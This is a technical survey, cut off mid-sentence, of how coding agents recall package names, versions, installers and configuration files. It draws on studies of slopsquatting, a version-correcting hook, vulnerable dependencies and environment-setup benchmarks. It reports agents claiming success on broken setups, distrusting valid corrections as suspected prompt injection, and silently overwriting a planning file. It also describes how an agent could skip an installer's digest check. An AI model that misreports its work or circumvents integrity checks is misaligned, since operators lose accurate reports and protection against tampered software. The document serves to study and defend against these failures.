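An agent can get a name wrong even when the user has just typed it correctly. The researchers asked OpenClaw, a personal assistant, to install "skill vetter", a popular add-on from its marketplace. The add-on's identifier is `skill-vetter`, but in 38 of 40 trials the assistant tried to install `vetter`, which nobody had registered. The researchers attribute this to the marketplace's installation guide, which repeats the word "skill" so often that the models seem to treat it as filler. In the other two trials, the assistant installed `skill-vetter-v2`,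 which was not the add-on requested but would have passed an existence check because it is real.

A correct name can also lead to the wrong package if the agent looks in the wrong registry. Many companies keep private packages in their own registries. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* recounts how the security researcher Alex Birsan got code into more than 35 major companies, including Apple and Microsoft, by publishing public packages with the same names as their private ones. Some package managers chose the public copy because it had a higher version number. According to the article, models may have learned private names from leaked code and could suggest them to outsiders as well as employees, though no attack using this is known.

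### What each defense catches

The main defenses differ in whether they deal with names that don't exist, names that belong to the wrong project, or both.

| Defense | Name that nobody has registered | Real package that isn't the one meant |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: add relevant package names to the prompt | The model writes it less often | The model can still choose it |
| Restrict output to a registry list | The model can't write it | The model can write it if it is on the list |
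| Check that the name exists | The check rejects it | The check accepts it |
| Check the owner and history | The check rejects it | The check can catch it |

**Retrieval** gives the model real names to choose from. Spracklen and colleagues built a database from the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages and added the five most relevant entries to each prompt. This reduced the share of invented packages in two small models, from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama but only from 16.1% to 12.2% for DeepSeek Coder.

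Djire and colleagues tested retrieval with eight small models and four programming languages. On average, the share of invented packages fell from 29.7% to 18.1%. It fell by about 11 percentage points for Python and more than 23 for both Ruby and Rust, but rose by 12.7 points for JavaScript. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm index or how they searched it. Retrieval can make results worse if the retrieved material is poor, so an operator would need to test it separately for each registry.

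Retrieval also helped when the prompt asked for a package that doesn't exist, as a user or an outdated web page might. On such Python prompts, one 4-billion-parameter model named nonexistent packages 77.2% of the time without retrieval and 11.4% with it.

**Restricting the output** removes invented names completely. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, describe a program that watches a model's output for an install command and then controls which tokens can come next. Let *L* be the list of valid package names and *p* the part of the name written so far. The program allows a token *t* only if

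some name in *L* begins with *p* followed by *t*

It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. The model can end the name only when *p* is a complete name in *L*.

In tests, none of the five small open models invented a package. The models took 7% to 28% longer to respond, and their scores on a standard coding test didn't change. By comparison, when Spracklen and colleagues retrained DeepSeek Coder on valid package names, its rate of invented packages fell to 2.7%, but its score on the same coding test fell by half.

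PackMonitor guarantees only that a package exists, and it could sometimes turn a harmless error into a wrong installation. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model needs `protobuf` but suggests `google-protobuf`, which isn't on their PyPI list. Once the model has written `google-`, PackMonitor can only steer it toward a real package whose name starts that way, so the model can no longer produce `protobuf`. Without the restriction, pip would have reported that `google-protobuf` doesn't exist, and the agent could have looked up the right name.

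The list is also a weak point, because if an attacker registers an invented name, the next update from PyPI adds it. A smaller list of vetted packages would avoid this, but someone has to maintain it. The tests covered only `pip install` commands in chat responses, not manifests or full agent sessions. The method also needs access to the model's token scores.

Existence checks take little effort, and package managers already perform one whenever they try to install something. A separate check is mostly useful earlier, for example in a hook that stops an agent from writing an unknown name into a manifest. If the agent responds to a failed check by recalling another name, that name may belong to a real but unrelated package. *package security defenses for ai agents* recommends logging failed installs, because they are likely to reveal invented names that attackers could claim.

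Asking the model whether a name is real is a poor substitute for querying the registry. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested were right more than 75% of the time, but the fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. When the researchers had CodeLlama review and correct its own package lists, its rate of invented packages fell only from 26.3% to 25.5%.

**Checks of owner and history** are the only checks in the table that address identity. They would have worked for librepods, because the real repository dates from September 2024 and has tens of thousands of stars, while the lookalike belonged to a brand-new account. For packages, *package security defenses for ai agents* suggests rejecting those below a certain age or popularity, requiring evidence of where a package came from, and having a person review new dependencies. It also proposes that agents wait 24 to 72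 hours before installing a newly published version, because most malicious packages disappear within days. But waiting helps only if someone notices the malware in time, and a malicious package that almost nobody installs could go unnoticed for much longer.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, automate such checks by combining an existence check with a classifier that looks at ten features of a package's name and PyPI record. Across 300 prompts, 76% of runs produced code with no invented packages. The rate of invented packages was at most 10% on routine tasks but 40% to 73% on prompts designed to provoke them, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of prompts.

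Age and popularity are only rough clues, since every legitimate project starts out new and unknown. They also don't show which of two established projects the user meant. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* recommends building a search into the tool that fetches repositories, so that the model can't skip it. It also suggests that GitHub stop different owners from reusing a project's name, but GitHub told the researchers that creating repositories under available names is expected behavior. For now, the agent and its harness have to establish who owns a repository.

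The best evidence is usually a record made by someone who already knew which project they wanted. For the booking site, the manifest and any surviving copy of the code are such records, and an agent that reads them doesn't need to recall a name. But the site has never used a PDF package, so the agent should get that package's name from the project's own documentation and tell the owner whose package it is about to install.

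## Recalled versions of dependencies

An agent that has found the right package still has to choose a version. A badly chosen version may lack years of security fixes, and it is harder to notice than an invented package name because it exists, installs without an error and often works.

### How a version gets into a manifest

If an agent runs `npm install react` without specifying a version, npm looks up the newest release in the registry, installs it and records it in the manifest. If the agent writes the manifest itself, the version number comes from the model's recall unless the agent has looked it up.

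A manifest can name one exact version, called a pin, or a range. A *stale version* is a declared version that doesn't resolve to the latest stable release. If the newest release of the Python package Requests is 2.34.2, `requests==2.31.0` is stale, but `requests>=2.31.0` is not, because it allows the newest release. A range with an upper limit can still go stale. In a July 2026 test at KTH, the Stockholm university where Sharma and colleagues work, Claude Code declared React as `^18.3.1`. The caret allows later releases of version 18 but not version 19, and React had reached 19.2.8.

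### How often agents declare stale versions

For the YUL study, Sharma and colleagues took the ten most downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems and wrote a one-line request for each that called for the package without naming it. The request for NumPy, for example, was to set up a Python project for heavy array and matrix computations. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempted each of the 60 tasks three times. The researchers compared the versions the agents declared with the newest releases as of October 2, 2026, excluding runs in which the agent did not use the package.

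| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The totals depend heavily on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. Without it, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

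On GitHub Actions, both agents wrote references such as `actions/checkout@v4` from memory. The "v4" is a tag, a label that the component's owner can move to different code. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the popular component `tj-actions/changed-files`. The attacker moved its release tags to malicious code, and every project that referred to the component by tag ran that code the next time its workflow started. A recalled tag can therefore be open to tampering as well as out of date. According to *package manager trends* (2026), pnpm (an alternative to npm) and the update bots Dependabot and Renovate have each added support for updating or locking these references.

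Maven shows how much a lookup helps. Opus queried Maven's central registry before writing the manifest in 24 of its 30 runs. DeepSeek did so in 14, mostly to look up a single framework. It typed most other library versions from memory, including version 5.11.4 of a testing library whose latest version was 6.1.3. DeepSeek also once correctly found that the newest release of a MySQL component was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

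On npm and PyPI, the agents avoided stale versions by using install commands or, in a few Python runs, ranges with no upper limit, so the zeros don't show that models remember those versions well. The npm result is also based on only nine of 30 runs, the ones in which Opus declared the expected package. If its true rate of stale versions were one in four, all nine would still be current about 8% of the time.

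In the earlier test at KTH, Claude Code skipped the install command and wrote an outdated exact version in nine of 20 small projects, including Requests 2.32.3 when 2.34.2 was available. No versions needed correcting in the three npm projects where it ran `npm install`.

### How the hook corrects a manifest

YUL, the hook that Sharma and colleagues built, checks dependency versions before an agent writes them to disk. In their example, an agent is about to save a Python manifest, `requirements.txt`, with three dependencies.

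| Declared in the file | What PyPI has | What the hook asks for |
|---|---|---|
| `numpy==1.26.4` | 2.5.4 is the newest | Version 2.5.4 |
| `pandas<3` | 3.0.6 is the newest | The range `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0` |
| `numpyfast` | No such package | A real package |

1. The agent asks the harness to write the file. The harness runs YUL first.
2. YUL extracts the dependencies and queries PyPI for the latest stable release of each.
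3. All three dependencies fail the check, so YUL blocks the write. The model receives the list of corrections instead of a confirmation.
4. The model tries again with a corrected file. YUL repeats the check, and the harness saves the file only when every dependency passes.

YUL also checks install commands that name a version, such as `npm install react@19.3.1`. It lets `npm install react` through because npm selects the newest release.

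The researchers ran all 60 tasks again with the hook installed. Opus first wrote a stale version in 42 of 144 valid runs, and 39 of those runs ended on the latest release. DeepSeek wrote one in 54 of 148 runs, and 52 ended on the latest release. These figures cover only the package each task was about, so a run in which YUL corrected four components counted as one success.

Two of Opus's three failures came from a Rust manifest that listed a package in a section for one type of Windows machine, and YUL didn't read that section. In the third, Opus kept an old version for compatibility. Some manifests would cause more trouble, such as `setup.py`, a Python program that can assemble its list of dependencies as it runs. A hook can't always find those dependencies by reading the file.

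The hook also needs a network connection. In the version KTH tested in July, the hook allowed the write if the registry query failed. This keeps a network fault from stopping the agent, but on a half-rebuilt server it could leave a recalled version in place without warning.

### When the model doesn't believe the registry

Both of DeepSeek's failures happened because it didn't trust the correction. Many of the versions that YUL suggested came out after DeepSeek's training. In nine of 30 GitHub Actions runs and two Maven runs, DeepSeek suspected a *prompt injection*, an attack that plants instructions in text the model will read. It reasoned in one run that a Java database release "doesn't sound real" and in another that "v7 doesn't exist", although version 7 was the current release.

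Sharma and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two agents to their harnesses. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, and its built-in instructions tell the model to treat hook messages as if the user had written them. OpenCode returned the same text as an error from its file-writing tool, without indicating who wrote it. Opus voiced no suspicion, but each model ran in only one harness, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from that of the model.

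DeepSeek had some reason to be careful. For GitHub Actions, YUL suggests a commit ID, a long string of letters and digits that identifies one exact state of the code. An unexplained message telling an agent to install code under such a string could well be an attack. In some runs DeepSeek compared the IDs with the official tags on GitHub, found that they matched and accepted the correction. Other runs failed because DeepSeek treated its own memory as evidence that a release didn't exist. Which messages an agent should obey is a wider question, but an agent can check whether a version exists with a query.

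### How many recalled versions have known vulnerabilities

The YUL study counts old versions, which aren't necessarily dangerous. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for known vulnerabilities instead. The researchers gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and asked for a version number beside each imported library. They then looked up each version in a database of publicly cataloged security flaws (CVEs).

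Depending on the model, 36.70% to 55.70% of the tasks included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Between 62.75% and 74.51% of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical. Between 72% and 91% of the flaws were public before the model's training cutoff.

Models tend to recall older releases even when their training data includes newer ones. The median version came out 9 to 31 months before the model's cutoff. The researchers attribute this to older releases having had more time to appear in tutorials, manifests and answers to questions. Models also tend to give the same release. When they gave a version for Requests, it was 2.31.0 in 75% of cases. A more recently trained model won't necessarily do better, since Qwen3.5 had both the latest cutoff and the longest lag.

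About 11% of the version numbers didn't exist. For example, several models named version 4.8.0 of the image library `opencv-python`, whose real version numbers have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74.

The 36.70–55.70% range probably overstates the harm from recall. When a model gave no version for a library, the researchers filled in the latest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases had known vulnerabilities. The most common vulnerable version was Django 6.0.1, which appeared 400 times across all ten models. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the cutoff of nine of the ten models, so the researchers probably filled in most of those 400 cases. The test also included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and a program may never use the flawed part of a library.

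The researchers tried two ways to improve the models' choices.

| Prompt | Tasks with a known vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Name a version for each library | 36.7–55.7% |
| The same, with an instruction to avoid vulnerable versions | 36.8–54.9% |
| The same, with safe versions supplied | 10.9–27.6% |

The instruction made almost no difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with it. Supplying versions that the researchers had looked up worked much better. Some risk remained because models added libraries that weren't on the list, and because some libraries had no release without a known flaw.

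Old versions also caused installation failures. Wang and colleagues used a second set of programming tasks to check whether the named versions would install and were compatible with the generated code. DeepSeek V3.2's answers passed for 91% of tasks under Python 3.10 but only 34% under Python 3.12, largely because many older packages rely on a module that Python 3.12 removed. This could easily affect the booking site, because a fresh operating system is likely to come with a newer Python than the old server had, and versions recalled from old tutorials may not install on it.

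### What agents choose in real projects

Agents working on real code choose vulnerable versions far less often than these tests might suggest. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Of the versions that agents added or updated to, 2.46% had a vulnerability that was already public when the agent opened the pull request, compared with 1.64% for people. In Wang and colleagues' test, the comparable share was 33% to 46%.

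Several differences could explain the gap. Agents can run package manager commands and read a project's existing files, while Wang and colleagues asked models directly to name a version for every library. Their sample also left out libraries with no recorded flaws, and they counted flaws that became public after the models were trained.

When agents in the pull requests chose a vulnerable version, a patched one was available 86.58% of the time. Reaching a patched version meant moving to a new major version for 36.8% of those choices, compared with 12.9% for people, and such a move often requires changes to the code. Overall, the agents' changes fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, a net increase of 98. People fixed 1,975 and introduced 659, a net reduction of 1,316.

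The comparison between agents and people isn't fair because nobody matched their tasks, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge. The human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for the agents. Some people may have been doing planned rounds of upgrades, which would fix many vulnerabilities.

It is also unclear how often agents face this choice. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a new dependency, and that 75% of the added dependencies specified a version, though not necessarily a current one. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 additions in four programming languages, while Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 by agents in the same collection of pull requests, across seven ecosystems. The extra ecosystems seem unlikely to explain the difference.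 Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, so their method may have missed many.

Singla and colleagues propose a test called DepDec-Bench to measure these decisions. An agent would have to get a project's tests to pass, and would lose points for adding an unneeded package or choosing a version with a known flaw. Each task would come with and without a written policy, to separate following a rule from exercising good judgment. So far it is only a design, with no scores for any agent.

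### When the newest release is the wrong one

The latest release, which YUL treats as the right answer, is sometimes the wrong one. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, both agents chose an old version of a set of Go tools because later versions needed a newer Go than the machine had. For a Kotlin project that had to run on Java 7, both usually chose a Kotlin release old enough to support it. DeepSeek found one by building the project with older and older releases until one worked.

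The study counts these choices as stale. They can't account for much of the total, since most of the stale runs came from GitHub Actions, but they do affect how to read the correction rates. A run counts as corrected if it ends on the latest release, so the study records a success even when an agent abandons a sensible old version because of the hook. A hook for real projects would need a way to accept an old version when the agent can give a reason, such as a failed build.

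The booking site needs such an exception too, because its lockfile gives the versions that worked before the crash. YUL doesn't check the manifest if the agent downloads it with the rest of the code, but if the agent writes out the same file itself, YUL blocks the old versions and prompts for new ones. That would turn a restoration into an upgrade, and the owner might have trouble telling whether a fault came from the rebuild or the new versions.

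New releases can also be malicious. In September 2025, an attacker took over one maintainer's npm account and published altered versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, npm removed them after about two hours. During that time, a hook that required the newest release would have directed agents to the malicious versions.

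The usual defense is a waiting period, or *cooldown*. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had set one in Dependabot by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common choice. In July, Dependabot began waiting three days by default (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Security updates still go out immediately, because delaying them would leave known vulnerabilities unpatched. Package managers have added similar settings, and pnpm has waited one day by default since version 11 (mcollina, *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*).

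GitHub bases the three-day wait on a review of 21 attacks between 2018 and 2026, and argues that waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant for months. The setting can also fail without anyone noticing. *this week in package management* (2026) describes a developer who had set a waiting period, but whose copy of pnpm was too old to recognize the setting and installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. According to *package manager trends*, npm 12 and pnpm 12 now report an error for settings they don't recognize.

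Waiting a few days is very different from relying on recall. A seven-day wait leaves a project about a week behind and can allow exceptions for urgent fixes, while the versions in Wang and colleagues' test were typically already months or years old when the model's training ended. To apply a waiting period, an agent also has to look up when a release came out and whether it fixes a published vulnerability.

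An operator who uses both a hook like YUL and a waiting period would have to make them compatible. Otherwise, on the day a package gets a new release, the hook will accept only that release and the package manager will refuse to install it. The hook could require the newest release that has passed the waiting period, with an exception for security fixes.

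## Installers and configuration files rewritten from memory

An agent can look up a package version with one query, but an installer or configuration file may contain a hundred details, and the only reliable way to get them all is usually to fetch the file. If the agent rebuilding the booking site writes the file from memory instead, the file may run even though some lines are missing or wrong, as happened with the nginx configuration that left the staff page open.

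### What an installer does

The install script for K3s, a lightweight version of the container-management system Kubernetes, does much more than copy a program onto a machine. A shorter script written from memory could skip most of its steps and still install a working copy of K3s on a typical test server.

| What the script does | What happens if a rewrite leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Detects the processor type and picks the matching download | The program works on common servers but won't start on others |
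| Looks up the current stable release | An older, recalled version installs normally |
| Compares the download's digest with the published one | Nothing changes unless the file is damaged or altered |
| Makes the administrator account the program's owner | The program runs, but another user may be able to replace it |
| Installs a policy for SELinux, which limits what each program may do | K3s works on machines without SELinux but may fail on those that enforce it |
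| Creates a service that starts at boot | K3s runs until the first reboot |
| Makes the file of secret settings private before writing to it | K3s runs, but other users may be able to read the secrets |
| Writes an uninstall script | Nobody notices until they try to remove K3s |

The script also avoids disturbing what is already on the machine. If the machine has its own copy of `kubectl`, the usual command for controlling Kubernetes, the script leaves it alone. It compares digests of the program and its settings before and after the installation, and doesn't restart K3s if neither has changed.

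Some installers also convert old data to a new format. If a rewrite left out this step, tests on a fresh machine wouldn't reveal the omission, because there would be no old data to convert. The K3s script doesn't convert data, but before some upgrades it removes an old SELinux module so that a related package can upgrade safely.

K3s is popular and its install script is public, so a model may recall much of it. But the script has changed. Users could once set a variable called `GITHUB_URL` to download K3s from a different address. The current script warns that this variable no longer works, then downloads from the default address. An agent that relies on the old instructions could therefore install the default copy by mistake, instead of a company's own approved copy.

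Official installers can have gaps too. JetBrains' *Junie CLI Installer*, which installs a coding agent, checks the digest when it fetches the newest release but skips the check when the user requests a specific version. It also doesn't write an uninstall script. Fetching the official file ensures that the agent runs what the vendor published, but it doesn't fix these gaps.

### What a configuration file records

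Near its end, the K3s script writes a configuration file for systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines. An agent could work out some of the file's settings from general knowledge, but others come from K3s's developers or the machine's owner.

| Setting | Where an agent can get it |
|---|---|
| Start after the network is ready, and restart after a crash | General knowledge of Linux services |
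| Stop only the main process when the service stops | K3s's published file |
| Allow 1,048,576 open files and unlimited processes | K3s's published file |
| Run without Traefik, a web proxy that K3s normally includes | The owner's records |
| Address of the main server and the token for joining it | The owner's records or the main server |
| Proxy for outgoing internet traffic | The owner's network settings |

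According to K3s' *Quick start*, the K3s service restarts automatically after a reboot or a crash. Most agents would know how to arrange that, but they could more easily miss the rule that systemd should stop only the main process. Without it, systemd also stops the other processes that K3s started, so restarting K3s can interrupt the programs running in its containers. An agent that tested only whether K3s starts wouldn't find this problem.

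A comment in the file explains that the number of processes is unlimited because enforcing these limits makes the kernel do extra accounting, which slows the machine. An agent could easily mistake the setting for carelessness and replace it with a more cautious number. Many local fixes have no such comment. Suppose the owner of the booking site once raised nginx's upload limit because customers couldn't send photos of their IDs. If a new configuration used the default limit, the booking page would still load, but the uploads would start failing again.

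Ports, certificate paths and the office network's address are also local facts, which a model can only guess. Secret keys are a special case because an agent can sometimes generate a new one. If the key only signs login sessions, replacing it logs everyone out but the site keeps working. But if the old key encrypted stored customer data, a new one can't decrypt it.

Running the official installer doesn't recover a machine's local settings either. If the rebuilt machine was part of a larger K3s cluster and the agent runs the installer without the main server's address, the script finishes normally and sets up a separate server. Rerunning the installer on an existing machine without the original options replaces the service file with one that lacks them.

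Some software reduces this risk by keeping local settings in a separate file. Ollama, a program for running language models, recommends an override file for its systemd service. systemd reads the main file and then the override, so an agent can restore or replace the main file without touching the owner's changes.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a file contains *n* details, and the agent gets each one right with probability *q*. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole file is right is

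P(all right) = qⁿ

If an agent recalls each of a file's 100 details independently with 99% accuracy, the probability that the whole file is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Nearly two files in three would contain at least one error.

| Accuracy on each detail | All of 20 details right | All of 100 details right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

But real errors aren't independent. If the 100 details come in ten groups of ten, and each group is either all right or all wrong, the probability of a perfect file rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Details can also constrain each other. *SetupX* (2026) describes a Python project, acme, whose versions of the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and JAX depend so strictly on each other that an agent failed even after several retries.

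Accuracy also varies from line to line. Suppose the agent is certain to get 99 of 100 details right but cannot know the last one, such as an existing password. Its average accuracy is 99%, but it has almost no chance of producing a working file. This example describes a configuration file with local secrets better than the formula does, and a more capable model wouldn't solve the problem.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how errors build up in practice. The study gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including code, accounting and music notation. Each model made a complex change, such as splitting a ledger into several files, and then had to undo it. A perfect model would return the original document each time.

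After ten such round trips, the three strongest models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. Its score would have fallen to about 56% if every round trip had done as much damage as the first, but most of the loss came from occasional large failures. Round trips that lowered its score by at least ten percentage points accounted for about 81% of its total loss, and 45% of its runs had no such failure.

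The result is worrying for file rewriting because the models were given the full text. But it doesn't show that a quarter of any rewritten configuration will be wrong. Python files survived almost intact with 17 of the 19 models, and Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the test as a deliberate stress test with little human oversight. Models were also improving quickly, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later.

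### What environment-setup tests measure

Most of the relevant tests have an agent set up a coding project on a clean machine. The agent can read the project's files, run commands and respond to errors, so the scores reflect how well it reads files and fixes errors as well as what it recalls. None of the tests described here compares an official installer with a rewritten one.

Scores have risen a lot since early 2025. In *EnvBench* (2025), the best method configured 6.69% of 329 Python projects and 29.47% of 665 projects in Java and related languages. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) reported success rates of 38.9% to 57.4% for setting up repositories and 20.0% to 53.3% for configuring local databases. In November 2026, the *HerAgent* system with GPT-5.4 set up 90.7% of 54 SetupBench repositories in at least one of three attempts. Its success rate in a single round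 was between 68.5% and 75.9%.

The harness accounts for some of the progress. On Installamatic, a test with 40 Python projects, HerAgent scored 85.0% with GPT-4o mini. Installamatic's own agent scored 52.0% with the same model, even though it had ten attempts at each project and HerAgent had three.

Harder tasks and stricter checks still produce low scores. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues) found a success rate of at most 37.7% on 40 repositories in nine programming languages. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had five models install software from published research papers on bare machines, then ran part of each paper's experiment. The models succeeded on 7.8% to 51.0% of the 51 tasks.

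The DeployBench failures show that a broken setup can easily pass for a working one. Of 181 failed runs, 99 passed a general check for crashes and missing packages but failed the check specific to the paper. In 102 of the failed runs, the agent had decided it was finished, and in 60 of those it reported success. In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex successfully tested a small part of the software on a toy model it had written, but it had never installed a library that the paper's experiment needed.

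Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, found a similar problem with fixes that the agent didn't record. They had Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, write a Dockerfile (a recipe for building the environment from scratch) for each of 200 Python projects. It succeeded on 71.5%. In 22 of the 57 failures, the Dockerfile wouldn't build because the agent had stopped once the tests loaded in the environment it had been changing by hand. The researchers' own system, which rebuilt everything in a fresh environment before finishing, succeeded on 81.0%, and only one of its Dockerfiles failed to build.

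Even in the environments that the system built successfully, many of the projects' tests failed when run. More than half of these failures were of a type that mainly occurs when a service such as a database isn't running. Another 22% involved missing settings, such as environment variables. Loading the tests without running them hadn't revealed either problem.

Records of past fixes can help. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 667 problems from earlier setup attempts, each with its cause and a command that fixed it. An agent that searched this collection succeeded on 75% of 112 projects in nine languages, more than any other method tested. The fixes were general, such as installing a missing system library. For the booking site, the equivalent would be the owner's notes on what went wrong last time.

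### Rewriting, patching and restoring

If an agent has the old file, it can rewrite the whole file or *patch* it, changing only the lines that need to change. Patching puts fewer details at risk. If an agent gets each line right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of rewriting a 100-line file without a mistake, but a 97% chance if it changes only three lines. The other 97 lines stay as they were, including any that the agent doesn't understand.

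The best experimental evidence comes from *HerAgent*, which divides a setup script into blocks, such as system packages or project dependencies. It checks each block and saves a snapshot of the machine before starting the next. *HerAgent* compared several ways of responding to a failure, using GPT-5.4 on the 54 SetupBench repositories.

| Response to a failure | Repositories set up |
|---|---|
| Patch the failed block and run it again from the last snapshot | 90.7% |
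| Write the failed block again | 74.1% |
| Write the whole script again | 46.3% |
| Fix the running machine without updating the script | 25.9% |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because both versions kept the blocks and snapshots. Patching succeeded on 49 repositories and rewriting on 40. Both did equally well on the agent's own checks in the first pass, but patching led by three repositories after a rebuild from the finished script and by nine in an outside test. The whole-script version also lost the blocks and snapshots, so its low score isn't due to rewriting alone. In all of these tests the agent was repairing its own script, and a vendor's tested installer probably contains more worth preserving.

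The last row of the table shows the risk of rebuilding an old server from its setup script. In that version, two thirds of the setups passed the agent's checks on the running machine, but only 37% passed after a rebuild from the script. The booking site's old server may well have depended on a command that someone typed two years ago and never wrote down. If so, even a perfect copy of the setup script won't reproduce the server.

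Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models often still wrote out whole files instead of patching them, and all four did slightly worse than without the tools. GPT-4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. The researchers call their harness basic, so models might do better with a good tool for replacing specific lines.

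A lockfile needs different treatment because a package manager can generate it. Suppose the booking site's manifest allows any version of Requests from 2.31.0 upward, and its lockfile records 2.32.3. Restoring the lockfile brings back 2.32.3. Regenerating it selects from today's releases, which might give 2.34.2 and new versions of many indirect dependencies. The new lockfile would be valid, but installing from it would upgrade the site's dependencies. If the new operating system requires an upgrade, the agent should tell the owner and test the site again.

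An agent should never write a lockfile from memory. A SHA-256 digest has 64 characters, and one wrong character makes the package manager reject the download. Someone will notice that error unless the agent responds by deleting the digests.

No one knows how often agents recreate lost files when they could restore them, and the available accounts are anecdotes. One is *Silent Corruption* (Bob, 2026), a blog post by an autonomous agent. One of Bob's sessions was supposed to add a test result to a planning file but replaced all 248 lines with a single bullet point. No error appeared, and a later session noticed only because another program reported that it was tracking zero ideas. Bob restored the file from its version history in about ten minutes and then added the missing result. The post suggests a hook that flags any change that removes more than half of such a file.

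### Letting an agent do the installing

Some developers would rather have an agent install software than run a fixed script. In *Agentic Software Installer*, Lyu describes using the coding agent Cline to install an add-on from its documentation. The agent created folders, installed dependencies and built the program. Lyu argues that an agent can handle differences between machines that a script's developer didn't foresee, and can install missing basics such as the language runtime, which package managers often don't supply.

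Lyu also found drawbacks. The agent missed the machine's copy of Node.js, which was in an unusual place, so Lyu had to correct the path by hand. An agent may also make different choices each time, put files in unexpected places or leave passwords in a chat history. For critical software, Lyu recommends that the agent start from the developer's script and depart from it only when necessary.

The documentation company Mintlify proposed install.md, a standard for written installation instructions that an agent carries out. In a Hacker News discussion, a Mintlify employee said that agents had performed much worse when given ordinary install scripts, but gave no figures. Mintlify also argued that plain-language instructions are easier to review and that users can approve each command. Critics replied that people can read scripts too, and that a script does the same thing each time in the same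 situation. The employee accepted the second point and said the company would add it to the proposal's list of downsides.

The critics are right about machines on which the script already works, since an agent can only add ways to fail there. The case for an agent is stronger when the software has no installer or the machine is unusual, but even then the agent may not need to write its own script. For example, the K3s installer has settings for the version, the folders and the service's startup options, so an agent can adapt the installation without changing the developers' steps.

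One commenter in the discussion suggested a hybrid: run the official installer first, and bring in an agent only if it fails. If the installer works on a share *p* of machines and the agent rescues a share *r* of the rest, the overall success rate is

p + (1 − p) · r

If the installer works on 95% of machines and the agent fixes half of the rest (both figures are invented), the hybrid succeeds on 97.5%. Its success rate can't be lower than the installer's alone, but that rate leaves out any damage the agent does during a failed rescue. It also counts an installation with the wrong local settings as a success, because the installer reports no error and the agent never gets involved. Nobody seems to have tested the hybrid against either method alone.

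The agent also has to understand why the installer stopped. If K3s's script can't find systemd or OpenRC, the two service managers it supports, an agent could reasonably write a service file for a different one. Working around a digest mismatch would not be reasonable, because the script stops there to keep a damaged or altered program off the machine. An agent could still do so by downloading the file separately and using the script's setting for skipping the download. That setting also skips the digest check, so the installation would complete without an error.

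## What the agent believes about the machine and what is there

An agent can download an installer, but it can learn a particular machine's condition only by examining it. Each command shows only a small part of the machine. If the agent rebuilding the booking site lists the files in one folder, it learns nothing about which ports are open, and another program may change the folder a minute later.

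The agent infers most of what it believes about the server from partial evidence, and those beliefs can be badly wrong without causing an error.

### Belief states

A *belief state* gives a probability for each condition the machine could be in, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, define it, slightly simplified, as

b_t(s) = P(S_t = s | h_t)

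Here S_t is the machine's true state at step *t*, *s* is a possible state, and h_t is the history of the agent's actions and observations. After each action, the agent updates its belief twice, first to account for what the action probably did and then to account for what it observes.

Suppose the agent runs a command to create a folder, and such commands work 98% of the time. The probability that the folder exists is now 98%. The agent then lists the parent folder, and the new one isn't there. If a listing misses an existing folder once in 1,000 times, the probability falls to

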